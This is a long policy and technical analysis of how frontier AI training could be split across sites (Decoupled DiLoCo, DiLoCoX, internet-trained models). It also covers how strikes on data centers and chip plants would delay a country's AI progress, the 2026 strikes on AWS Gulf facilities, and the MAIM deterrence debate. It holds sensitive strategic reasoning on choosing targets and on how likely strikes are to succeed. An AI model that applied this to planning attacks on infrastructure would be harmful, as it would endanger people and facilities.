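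The published tests are good evidence that eight copies can work with little loss for models of up to 9 billion parameters. They provide much less evidence about 23 copies, one for each site in Epoch AI's design, or about the 100 or more needed to keep each site below 100 megawatts. An operator could use fewer copies by joining nearby sites into one learner with fast links, but that learner would pause whenever one of its sites failed and would have to reorganize without that site.

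Each learner also has to hold the whole model. For 1 trillion parameters, the parameters and the inner optimizer's records take about 12 terabytes at 32 bits per number, which would fill the memory of 150 H100 chips before any training began. A large site could easily meet this minimum, but many small computing centers could not. DiLoCoX, the run involving China Mobile, relaxed the requirement by dividing each copy among several groups of chips.

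### From failed chips to a lost site

Google DeepMind presents Decoupled DiLoCo as a way to cope with unreliable hardware and use spare chips, and does not claim that it would protect a run from attack. The closest evidence is in the announcement, where Douillard reports that training continued after entire learners were lost, and that the learners rejoined when they became available again. If each site were one learner, the software would at first treat a site destroyed in an attack as the same kind of failure, but that learner would not return.

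With a goodput of 88%, the simulated failures removed 12% of the computing on average. That is roughly one learner in eight, or about as much as the loss of one site would remove. But the failures affected every learner in turn, and the failed chips came back, whereas an attack that destroyed a site would remove its chips for the rest of the run.

The synchronizer does not wait for lost learners, so training steps would continue at almost the same pace. Each step would process less text, however. The operator could finish on schedule with a model trained on less text than planned, or continue until the surviving sites had made up the difference. For a 100-day run on eight equal sites, with the loss on day 50, the choice looks like this:

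| Sites lost for good | Share of planned text processed by day 100 | Extra days to process all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 7 |
| 2 | 88% | 17 |
| 4 | 75% | 50 |
| 7 | 56% | 350 |

Finishing on schedule may be the better choice when few sites are lost. In the team's tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, training on ten times as much text raised the average text score by about 8 points, and a further fivefold increase raised it by about 3. If scores changed smoothly between those points, training on 25% less text would lower the score by about half a point to one point. The loss could be different for frontier models, but a rival that destroyed half the sites late in a run might make the resulting model only slightly worse. The attack would do more damage to the next run, which would start with half the computing power.

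Spare chips elsewhere could replace some of the lost ones, because new learners can join a run in the same way that returning ones do. In one test, the team started with four learners and added up to 12 more for part of the run, which finished in 62% of the original time with almost the same scores. This is useful to a country with many computing centers, provided each is large enough to hold a copy of the model. The spare chips may also be needed for other work. In *Not Every Sync Is Safe*, Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues (2026) ran DiLoCo on a machine that was also answering users' requests, and found that each exchange could delay the answers. Scheduling the exchanges for quiet moments instead of random ones reduced the share of late answers from 6.5% to 5.1%. They used a single machine with eight GPUs, so the effect across many sites is unknown.

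The simulation also assumes that failures are independent, and its most impressive results depend on this. With 1.2 million chips split equally between two learners, at least one learner was training 90% of the time. The table for a single elastic system of 600,000 chips, the size of one learner, shows it training 69% of the time. If the learners fail independently, both are down about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31), which accounts for the 90%. With four or more learners, the simulated system was almost never completely idle, because all of them were very unlikely to be down at once.

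An attacker would coordinate its targets, so several sites could be lost on the same day. Sites that share a power grid or a long-distance cable could also fail together without each being attacked. In the test across the United States, three of the eight learners were in the West and two in the South. If learners in the same region depended on the same infrastructure, one event could remove two or three of them. With a quorum of one, the run could in principle continue on a single learner, but the last row of the table above shows that this would help little.

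A run also depends on the synchronizer, which holds the official version of the shared model and is divided into as many parts as there are learners. When a learner fails, its part of the synchronizer stays up and records a contribution of zero. This works when chips fail but the processors beside them keep running, as usually happens with hardware faults. If an operator put each part at the same site as its learner, destroying the site would remove both. The paper describes how the system continues without a learner, but not without part of the synchronizer. The run would probably restart from a checkpoint, which the system keeps as a fallback for extreme failures.

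Such a restart need not be difficult, because the synchronizer needs no scarce AI chips and every surviving learner has a nearly current copy of the model. Until someone restored the synchronizer, the learners would continue to train, but their copies would drift apart. An operator preparing for an attack could keep standby processors and recent checkpoints at several sites, but the team reports no test of this.

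Another approach, from Koneputugodage and colleagues, has no central synchronizer. Pairs of learners average their models directly, and a missed exchange only leaves the copies slightly less alike. Each round of random pairing roughly halves the disagreement between them. In tests on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the method kept chips busier than DiLoCo and handled failed connections better, while training progress was comparable or nearly the same. The method removes one shared point of failure, but some versions still use a global average in the background, because pairwise averaging alone leaves the copies less closely aligned.

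## DiLoCoX and China Mobile: a 107-billion-parameter model over slow links

In June 2025, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a team from China Mobile and the startup 0G Labs had trained a model with 107 billion parameters while limiting the connections between its copies to 1 Gbps. The largest model for which Google DeepMind published benchmark scores under Decoupled DiLoCo had 9 billion parameters, and the link in China Telecom's 500 km trial was 3,200 times faster. But the DiLoCoX run was a short test on 160 chips, and the team used software to create the slow connections.

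### What DiLoCoX adds to DiLoCo

In DiLoCo, copies of a model train separately for many steps and then average their changes. OpenDiLoCo, a public version of the method, requires every chip to hold all the parameters and the inner optimizer's records. At 16 bits each, 107 billion parameters take 214 gigabytes, and the chips in this experiment had 40 gigabytes of memory. DiLoCoX therefore uses pipeline parallelism inside each copy, so each chip holds only a few layers.

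Each chip also runs both DiLoCo optimizers, inner and outer, for its own layers only. At each exchange, it averages its changes with those of the chips that hold the same layers in the other copies. OpenDiLoCo puts the outer optimizer's records on one chip in each server, so that chip's memory fills up before the others'.

The third change delays each average by one round so that the chips can keep training during the exchange. If a round has 125 steps, the chips send the weight changes from steps 1 to 125 while they run steps 126 to 250, and apply the average after step 250. The method therefore relies on the weight changes being similar from one round to the next.

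Finally, DiLoCoX compresses the changes that clusters send each other. Qi and colleagues calculate that three clusters sharing a 100-billion-parameter model would send 533 gigabytes per exchange without compression. That takes 1.18 hours at 1 Gbps, while 500 training steps of one second each take about 8 minutes. DiLoCoX replaces each large table of changes with two narrower ones whose product is close to the original. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million entries, while two tables of 8,192 by 2,048 have 34 million in total. Storing each entry in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks the data by another factor of four.

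Each exchange is therefore about eight times smaller. With one exchange every 125 steps, the total traffic falls by a factor of 125 × 2 × 4 = 1,000. In its blog post *DiLoCoX*, the startup 0G attributes the whole thousandfold reduction to compression, but most of it comes from exchanging less often.

The compression is "adaptive" because the software can narrow the tables as training goes on. In theory, the changes gradually concentrate in fewer directions, so narrower tables lose little information. This feature had little time to work in the experiment, which lasted only 32 rounds (4,000 steps at 125 per round).

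### A short run on 160 chips

Qi and colleagues used the design of Qwen1.5, an open model from Alibaba, but cut it from 80 layers to 78 to save memory. They trained the model on 20 servers with eight Nvidia A800 chips each. The A800 is a version of the A100 with slower connections, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Together, the 160 chips have about as much raw computing power as 50 H100s. Training ran for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words.

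| Method | Loss | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, full exchange at every step | 3.90 | 49 | 10.4 |
| DiLoCoX without adaptive compression | 4.02 | 56 | 1,168 |
| DiLoCoX without the one-round delay | 4.15 | 63 | 2,197 |
| Full DiLoCoX | 4.20 | 67 | 3,728 |
| CocktailSGD, a method with heavier compression | 5.23 | 187 | 2,427 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. DiLoCoX reached a loss of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Because loss is a logarithm, this means DiLoCoX's perplexity, the measure used in the original DiLoCo tests, is 35% worse. Qi and colleagues call the gap negligible, and 0G puts it at 7.7% by comparing the loss figures directly. In a test with 1.3 billion parameters, the gap in loss was 0.21 rather than 0.30.

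That smaller model reached a loss of 4.06 with ordinary training, so a model 80 times its size did only slightly better. Both runs ended long before the larger model could benefit from its size, and the results cannot show whether the gap would close or widen in a full run. The paper gives no benchmark scores.

The team did not publish its batch size, but the speed of data parallelism implies an upper limit. The gradient is 1.7 terabits at 16 bits per entry. Even if all of it had to cross a 1 Gbps connection twice, each step would take about 57 minutes and, at data parallelism's 10.4 tokens per second, process about 36,000 tokens. If DiLoCoX used the same batch size, it trained on at most 140 million tokens in total. DeepSeek V3 trained on about 100,000 times as many.

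### What the 357 measures

DiLoCoX is best known for running 357 times as fast as "AllReduce", the standard operation for summing gradients across chips. It processed 3,728 tokens per second, compared with 10.4 for AllReduce on the same chips and under the same 1 Gbps limit. But the AllReduce run exchanged the full gradient at every step. Few developers would train a 107-billion-parameter model that way, and almost any low-communication method would look very fast by comparison.

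Qi and colleagues did not publish a speed for the same run over normal data center connections. If the 160 chips worked at 40% of their peak, they would process about 31,000 tokens per second, over eight times DiLoCoX's 3,728. Slow links may explain only part of that difference, because small batches and limited memory also slow chips down. At DiLoCoX's speed, training on 1 trillion tokens would take eight and a half years.

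0G also describes the 357-fold gain as one in "communication efficiency", but it is a gain in training speed. The thousandfold figure is the reduction in data sent.

### Where the chips were, and who ran the test

Qi and colleagues write that they used Linux traffic control, a standard tool for limiting network speed, "to emulate" slow decentralized networks. The paper does not name a location, but the servers were probably all in one data center, since their connections were fast enough to need slowing. The team did not report adding signal delay, lost packets or broken connections, all of which a real long-distance network would have.

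The limit applied only to traffic between copies of the model (data parallelism). The parameters and the inner optimizer's records take about 640 gigabytes even at 16 bits per number, twice the memory of an eight-chip server. Each copy was therefore probably spread over several servers that passed pipeline traffic between them at full speed. Repeating the run across real sites would require a group of well-connected servers at each one.

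In its blog post, 0G Labs acknowledges that it simulated the 1 Gbps links and calls the run a proof of concept. Its other publicity is less accurate. In July 2025 0G Labs (2025) quoted its chief executive, Michael Heinrich, on training enormous models "in truly decentralized settings". In March 2026 0G Labs (2026) claimed that the run had used ordinary internet connections, and called the research peer-reviewed, though it named only a preprint server, which does not peer-review papers.

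0G presented DiLoCoX mainly as the idea of Heinrich and its chief technology officer, Ming Wu, but China Mobile's part was larger than that suggests. Six of the paper's nine authors, including the first author, Ji Qi, work at China Mobile's software subsidiary in Suzhou, and three work at 0G. China Mobile probably also supplied the chips, since they were A800s, although the paper does not identify their owner. The paper's stated aim is to use computing power scattered across clusters with slow connections, which other Chinese organizations also want to do. It does not mention attacks.

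0G has a financial interest in the result because it sells computing and storage through a blockchain network and its digital token trades on several exchanges. Its March 2026 release lists $40 million in seed funding and an existing $250 million token commitment from investors. The release came out the same week that a rival network, Bittensor, was getting attention for a 72-billion-parameter model. At the time, 0G promised to retrain the 107-billion-parameter model in public and release it. In December, *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reported on a new 35-billion-parameter model and described one from May 2026 as the company's first in-house model.

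### Models that developers trained over the internet

Other groups have trained smaller models over real internet connections, and for much longer. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers at a time, from 30 providers who joined and left during the run. The chips spent 83% to 96% of their time computing. The largest such model of 2025, Nous Research's Consilience, had 40 billion parameters.

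*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training of Bittensor's 72-billion-parameter model of the same name and calls it the largest run of its kind. Anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed changes to the model, so the chips computed about 94.5% of the time.

Total computation is a better way to compare models than parameter count because it also reflects how much text a model trained on. It comes to about six operations per parameter for each token. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet in 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as xAI's Grok 4, released that July. That implies about 6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, the estimate used in the last column.

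| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 10,000 times as many |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2,000 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,300 times as many |
| DiLoCoX test (simulated links) | 2025 | 107 billion | at most 140 million | at most 9 × 10¹⁹ | over 6 million times as many |

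The DiLoCoX test had the most parameters and by far the least training. INTELLECT-1 used more than 600 times as much computation.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, however, it grew eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. The network that trained Covenant-72B had an effective speed of about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in late 2025. At that speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 21 years.

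Larger networks are possible. The volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would be enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation, and would provide about a thirtieth of the computation for Grok 4.

The best of these models are years behind in quality. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 65.6% for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. Consilience scored 24.2%. Covenant-72B still shows that a low-communication run on a large model can produce a normal result, which the DiLoCoX test was too short to show.

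Covenant-72B also provides evidence about losing participants, who came and went throughout the run. On average, about 24 were active and 17 contributed to each update, with a maximum of 20. The organizers kept a few spare participants to replace any who left. Participation was still lower than planned, and the team added 13,500 steps, about a week at the published speed, to reach its target amount of text. The participants exchanged data through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, so the run still depended on one company.

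### What slow links offer a state with fast fiber

A state that owns its fiber has little need to train a model like this one over 1 Gbps. China Telecom's 3.2 Tbps link would carry the 107-billion-parameter gradient in about half a second, compared with 29 minutes at 1 Gbps. The sites could then synchronize at every step and produce the same model as a single data center would, without losing quality to compression or late corrections.

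With DiLoCoX's settings, a model with 1 trillion parameters would send about 2 terabits every 125 steps. If each step takes 4.8 seconds, a 3.3 Gbps connection could finish each exchange before the next begins, while ordinary data parallelism needs 64 Tbps. But nobody has published a test of these settings on a fully trained model of that size.

Using more sites would also require more computation. From results on smaller models, Epoch AI calculates that training with DiLoCo on eight nodes instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same quality. Extending the same trend gives about 1.8 times as much for 23 sites and 2.5 times as much for 100. Google DeepMind's later tests with eight copies of the model found a smaller loss of efficiency, so these figures may be too high. Even a smaller increase would matter to China, where advanced chips are scarcer than fiber.

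A state that fears attack would most plausibly use low-communication training as a backup. If strikes or accidents cut the main cables between sites, a run that could switch to this kind of training might continue over a small fraction of the usual bandwidth. Qi and colleagues did not test such a switch or the loss of a copy of the model. Their method averages the changes from all the copies in one joint operation, so if a site disappeared, the run would probably stop until the operator restarted it without that site.

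## How long strikes would delay a country, and what dispersal changes

An attack on a data center interrupts the current training run and removes chips that the country would have used for later runs. The length of the delay depends on how many chips survive and how quickly the country can replace the rest. One researcher has built a quantitative model of such attacks on the United States and China, and has published a paper, a shorter summary, and a version of the model that readers can run.

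In this strike-delay model, even extensive attacks on computing power delay a country's progress toward superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes less than a year before the country would have reached superintelligence, the delay never exceeds three years. The researcher concludes that strikes could delay a determined state but not hold it back indefinitely.

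### How the model works

The calculation starts from the amount of training computation that would produce either a superhuman AI researcher or a superintelligence. These targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are measured in "effective" computation, so if a better training method gets the same result from half the arithmetic, every chip counts double.

The researcher then projects how much computing power each country will have. Growth in the world total comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and most of the other figures, including how each country's chips are divided among clusters, come from Epoch AI. Epoch AI has little data on China, so the researcher uses other estimates, which put China's share of the world's computing power at about 14%. The model lowers this to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States will have partly closed off imports,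 smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

Software progress also depends on computing power, because AI researchers need chips to test new methods. An attack therefore removes chips a country would train on and also slows its search for methods that use chips better. To estimate the delay, the researcher removes some share of the country's computing power, recalculates the growth of both computing power and software, and compares the date the country reaches the target with the date it would have reached it without the attack.

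### Why new chips make up for lost ones

In the mildest scenario, the attacker destroys the largest data centers, which hold 50% to 90% of the country's computing power. This delays the country very little. On current trends, each year adds more computing power than the year before, so most of what the country will use for its most advanced model has not been built yet.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a country's stock of chips doubles every year and that it will have enough for its target in T years. An attack today destroys a fraction f of the stock, but new chips keep arriving as planned. Taking today's stock as 1, the country needs 2^T, and t years after the attack it has 2^t − f. The delay in years is therefore:

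delay = log₂(2^T + f) − T

If the target is one year away, the country needs a stock of 2. If an attacker destroys 90% of its current stock, it reaches 2 after 1.54 years, about six months late.

| Time until the country would have had enough chips | Attacker destroys 50% once | Attacker destroys 90% once | Attacker destroys 90% now and 90% of all later chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (it has just enough today) | 7 months | 11 months | 3.3 years |
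| 1 year | 4 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 2 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 1 month | 2 months | 3.3 years |

The table leaves out the slowdown in software, which would lengthen every delay. The delays also depend on the growth rate. If the stock grew by half each year instead of doubling, the 11-month delay would become 19 months. This matters for China because its supply of advanced chips depends on export controls and on how fast its own manufacturers improve.

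An attacker could instead go after the supply of chips. Only a few plants make and package the most advanced ones, and the researcher estimates that losing them would probably remove more than 90% of future supply for years. At its peak, the delay from this strategy is nearly ten times as long as that from destroying data centers. But the strategy is most useful early, before a country has acquired most of the chips it needs. If chip production in the same simplified country stops for two years and then resumes where it left off, a target that was a year away is delayed by two years, while a target for which the country already has enough chips is not delayed at all.

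Striking early is also least convenient for the attacker, because that is when there is the least evidence that the rival is close to anything dangerous.

Attacking both data centers and chip supply mainly makes the effect last longer. If the country in the simplified model has just enough chips for its target, stopping production for two years causes no delay, and destroying 90% of the chips delays it by 11 months. Doing both delays it by almost three years, because the country cannot get new chips to replace the destroyed ones. In the harshest scenario, the attacker also destroys 90% of the computing power that comes online each month. Judging by the last column of the table, this delays the country much longer than a single attack, but it amounts to a continuing war.

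The researcher conservatively estimates that even a serious one-time attack would involve several dozen targets, and notes that one data center may need more than one successful strike. China would have more targets to hit than the United States would, because the United States has far more computing power.

### Pooling the surviving chips

AI companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and in most countries several companies compete for the available supply. After an attack, the state could also commandeer the surviving chips and give them to one project. The strike-delay model assumes that the leading company receives 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all that arrive later, and uses all of them for AI research and training. Before the attack, serving customers took up 37% of that company's computing power, a share that falls to about 9% over time in the model.

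This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip supply. If the attack hits only chip supply, the leading project can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the leading company owns 25% of the country's chips and uses 37% of those for customers, leaving about 16 of every 100 chips in the country for its research. Suppose also that the attack destroys the same share of every company's chips.

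| Share of the country's chips destroyed | Research chips without pooling | Research chips with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | not needed |
| 50% | 8 | 45 |
| 80% | 3 | 18 |
| 90% | 2 | 9 |

With pooling, the attacker has to destroy more than about 82% of the country's chips to leave the leading project with fewer chips than it started with. If customers take only 9% of the company's chips, the threshold is about 75%.

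A state can use this reserve only once, though. If it had already pooled its chips to win a race, as a government worried about superintelligence might well do, an attack that destroyed half of them would halve the project's computing power. The reserve therefore offsets the most damage for a country that has not yet pooled its chips.

Multi-site training also affects how much a country gains by pooling its surviving chips. When a state gives the leading company 90% of them, the chips stay in their original buildings. The company can use each site separately for experiments and for work that needs little traffic between sites, such as generating synthetic data. But unless it can split a pretraining run across sites or move the hardware, it can only start runs that fit at one surviving site.

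If the Chinese state commandeered the country's AI chips, separate ownership would no longer be an obstacle, but the chips' designs would still be incompatible.

### What the estimates leave open

The largest assumption is that the defender keeps building at the planned pace. The researcher acknowledges that attacks would scare off private investors and insurers, and that the results describe a government willing to pay whatever it takes to stay on schedule. If investment fell, new chips would arrive more slowly and the delay would grow. In the simplified calculation, halting chip installation for a year after the attack would add a year to every one-time delay for which the country still needed new chips.

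The researcher also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research, so software will improve quickly even with fewer chips. This is a major reason the delays are so short late in development. If software improves more slowly, an attack would set a country back further.

The strike-delay model covers only chips and the plants that make them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the threat in MAIM as extending to data centers and the energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Delaney mentored the researcher behind the model. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and economic sanctions, which the researcher suggests might deter states better than strikes. The estimates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what sabotage in general could achieve.

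Finally, the researcher assumes that companies will keep putting most of their chips into a small number of very large clusters, as they do now. This assumption affects the number of targets but not the delays, because the model measures an attack by the percentage of a country's computing power that it destroys. If a country spread the same chips across five times as many equal sites, an attacker would have to disable five times as many of them to cause the same loss and the same delay.

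Dispersal therefore helps a good deal against repeated attacks, in which the attacker has to find and disable every new site for years, but it does nothing to protect the plants that make chips. If dispersal means splitting training runs across sites, it also slows training, whether or not anyone attacks. A country whose stock of computing power doubles annually falls behind by log₂(1/0.9) years, or almost two months, if it loses 10% of its training speed to distance. At the 3% loss in China Telecom's better results, the delay is about 16 days.

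### Five sites or twenty-five

Two hypothetical countries have 1 million chips each. Country A has five sites of 200,000 chips, and country B has 25 sites of 40,000. Each needs 200,000 chips to finish a training run on time.

Country A can carry out the run at any one of its five sites, so an attacker has to disable all five to stop it. Country B needs five of its 25 sites working together, so it can lose 20 and still finish on time. Losing a 21st would leave it with 160,000 chips, which is too few. An attacker therefore has to disable about four times as many sites in country B. But without multi-site training, country B could not start the run at all, even in peacetime.

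If multi-site training is 10% slower, country B needs about 222,000 chips, or six sites, to stay on schedule. Losing a 20th site is enough to put it behind.

Few countries have sites of equal size. Country C also has 25 sites, but two have 250,000 chips each, three have 100,000 and twenty have 10,000. If an attacker starts with the largest, no remaining site can hold the run after the second loss. Multi-site training lets country C continue with two of the 100,000-chip sites, and later with one of them and ten small ones. After the fifth loss, the twenty small sites have exactly the 200,000 chips the run needs, and the sixth loss leaves too few.

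| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5 equal | 25 equal | 25 unequal |
| Losses that stop the run if it must fit at one site | 5 | 0 (it never fits) | 2 |
| Losses that stop the run with multi-site training | 5 | 21 | 6 |
| The same, if multi-site training is 10% slower | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Countries B and C have the same number of sites, but an attacker needs to disable 21 in B and six in C, so the number of sites is a poor measure of protection. Most of C's chips are in a few places, so its twenty small sites add little protection, and they would be the hardest to coordinate in a single training run.

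In the table, an attacker has to destroy all of country A's chips to stop the run but only 84% of country B's, because country A's last site is large enough to continue the run by itself, while country B's last four sites together are not. If every strike succeeds, dispersal raises the number of targets but slightly lowers the share of chips that the attacker has to destroy.

In practice some strikes would fail. If an attacker tries to disable every site in both countries and succeeds at each one 90% of the time, independently, it has a 59% chance of stopping the run in country A (0.9 to the fifth power) and a 90% chance in country B, where disabling 21 of the 25 sites is enough. If the success rate is 70%, those chances fall to 17% and 9%. Dispersal into equal sites makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the defender against an unreliable attack but makes a reliable attack more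 likely to stop the run.

However, the 21st loss would slow country B's run rather than stop it. Its remaining 160,000 chips could still finish a 100-day run in 125 days, or 139 if multi-site training is 10% slower. Country A has no chips left after its fifth loss. If an attacker strikes every site with a 90% success rate, both countries keep 100,000 chips on average, but country A loses all its chips 59% of the time and country B only 7% of the time.

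The attacker must also know where the sites are. If country B kept five of its sites secret, an attacker that disabled the other twenty would not stop the run. Country A would find it much harder to hide one of its 200,000-chip sites.

### When a restart elsewhere is enough

Country A never uses multi-site training in this example. If it loses the site where the run is under way, it restarts the run from a checkpoint at another site, displacing that site's other work. Multi-site training becomes valuable only when no surviving site is large enough for the run, as in country C after the second loss.

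China Telecom trained its leading model on a single cluster, and its chairman says the company has several of about that size. If it lost the cluster in use, it could in principle restart the run at another, provided that the clusters are at different sites and the chips are similar enough to run the same software. DeepSeek's V3 needed even fewer chips. For runs of this size, keeping a checkpoint in another city gives most of the protection of splitting the run across sites, at a small fraction of the cost.

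A run that fills the largest site would slow down if it had to move to any other single site. Suppose Alibaba used all of its Zhangbei site (about 130,000 H100-equivalents) for a 100-day run and lost the site on day 50. On Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia (about 81,000), the second half would take about 80 days instead of 50, so the model would arrive a month late even if the software moved over without trouble. Spreading the second half over several sites could remove that delay. A run that was already split before the strike might also avoid most of the interruption if it used a failure-tolerant method like Google DeepMind's.

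As frontier runs grow, they are more likely to need the largest site a country has. A country that plans to restart a run elsewhere after a strike has to keep a second site of that size, occupied with work it can interrupt. A country that can't afford a second site has more reason to learn multi-site training.

### The data centers hit in the Gulf

As far as public records show, no one has attacked a data center to stop a training run. But Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has confirmed that Iran damaged several of its commercial data centers in the Persian Gulf in 2026. According to company statements in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates in early March, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage,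 power cuts and water damage from firefighting.

Banking apps, corporate services and financial platforms in the region went down immediately, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The UAE usually requires domestic companies to keep their data in the country, but it let some companies move their data abroad.

AWS had built these services to survive the loss of a building. It groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into "availability zones" with separate power and networks, so customers who use several zones can keep operating if one fails. This design did not withstand the attacks in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that another zone there failed in April, which took the whole region offline, and that AWS said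 the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS lists all three zones in the UAE as affected, although drones directly hit only two facilities.

Zones in the same region are usually within about 100 km of each other. Purple Mountain Laboratories expects Chinese developers who have to split a run to use a similar arrangement, with two or three data centers in one city. The Gulf attacks are evidence that such sites can fail together, even when the operator designed them to fail separately.

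Copies stored far away worked much better. AWS says most customers resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Customers who had kept data only in Bahrain, or only in one of the UAE zones, lost it permanently. A training checkpoint stored in another region would likewise survive an attack like this, but one at a neighboring site might not.

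Repair has been slow. In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the lost data and gave no date for reopening the damaged sites. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), an AFP report published by Arab News, confirms that they remained offline. AWS says it is replacing equipment in the UAE and will report on progress "in the coming months", and it promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Repair therefore takes at least six months, and probably much longer in Bahrain, although the continuing war may have slowed the work. A state in a hurry might also rebuild faster than a company that can serve its customers from elsewhere.

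These were cloud sites, and there is no sign in public reports that anyone was training a frontier model there. According to the Wall Street Journal, AI data centers tend to be far larger, which makes them easier to hit, and each gigawatt costs at least $50 billion to build and equip. A damaged AI site would probably take longer to replace if chips were scarce.

The strike-delay model depends most on whether building continues after an attack, and in the Gulf it mostly has. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued without broad stoppages. Worldwide shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused delays, and insurance costs rose sharply.

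But private investors have become more cautious, as the researcher behind the model expected. OpenAI agreed to be the first tenant of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in the UAE, but more than a year later it had not signed a lease, according to the Journal. Tahir Gok, a consultant on data centers in the region, told EnterpriseAM that the Middle East had been one of the strongest markets at the start of the year, but that now "we need to wait and see." Most of the construction that has continued began before the war, so the next round of projects will be a better test of investor confidence.

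Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as possible targets in March, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament again threatened those who finance or supply AI companies that he accuses of helping military attacks. Repeated Iranian strikes on the same companies would resemble the model's harshest scenario more than a single strike.

The UAE has come closer than any other state to adopting dispersal after an attack. Officials have discussed underground data centers and drone defenses beside the computing halls. EnterpriseAM cites a Reuters report that the government may turn the 5-gigawatt campus into a network of data centers across the country, but has not finalized the plan. Ten equal sites would have 500 megawatts each, still large enough for satellites to find easily. All ten would be in a small country that Iran targeted with more than 2,800 drones and missiles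 during the war. Splitting one site into ten would help much less against an attacker with that many weapons than against one that could manage only a handful of strikes.

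## The dispute over whether a threat to strike survives dispersal

Disabling 21 sites is harder than disabling two, but a threat can deter a rival even if it would be hard to carry out. The rival only has to believe that a bid for superintelligence would probably do it more harm than good. Strategists have argued since March 2025 about whether MAIM could create that belief, and many of the objections involve dispersal. Most of them imagine the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage, but Delaney notes that the logic applies to any pair of rivals, so the arguments also apply to a China that spread its training runs over many sites.

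### What a threat needs in order to deter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds MAIM weak on most of them. The last column below adds the likely effect of splitting a training run across many sites.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Effect of dispersal |
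|---|---|---|
| A state cannot build the dangerous AI without crossing a red line | AI improves broadly and in small steps | None |
| The rival can tell when a state crosses the line | Outsiders can hardly measure a model's abilities | Worse, with more sites to watch |
| Both sides know where the line is | No one has defined it precisely | None |
| The rival is able to carry out its threat | Sabotage would delay a project but not stop it | Worse, with more targets |
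| The rival is willing to carry it out | Open attacks could lead to war | Worse, because the attack has to be larger |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | A delay is small next to global dominance | Worse, if the run continues elsewhere |
| The state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders reckless | None |

MIRI also distinguishes two kinds of threat. In deterrence by denial, a state expects its project to fail. In deterrence by punishment, it expects to suffer in other ways even if the project succeeds, for example through sanctions or attacks on unrelated targets. A threat to sabotage a training run is a threat of denial. If the run can continue at other sites, the attacker can threaten only a delay, and MIRI doubts that a delay would stop a state that thinks its survival is at stake. To deter such a state, the attacker would also have to threaten punishment,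 which is more likely to lead to a wider war.

MIRI's evidence on delay comes partly from two tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and the result of such a game depends on what its designers assume about sabotage.

### Why critics expect sabotage to fail

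Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They think MAIM clearly fails on four, including visible warning signs and clear red lines. They consider it uncertain whether an attack would succeed, because the owner of a damaged data center could rebuild it, move the training somewhere else, put new facilities underground or use decentralized training. They argue that a state can't make a credible threat if it isn't confident of success.

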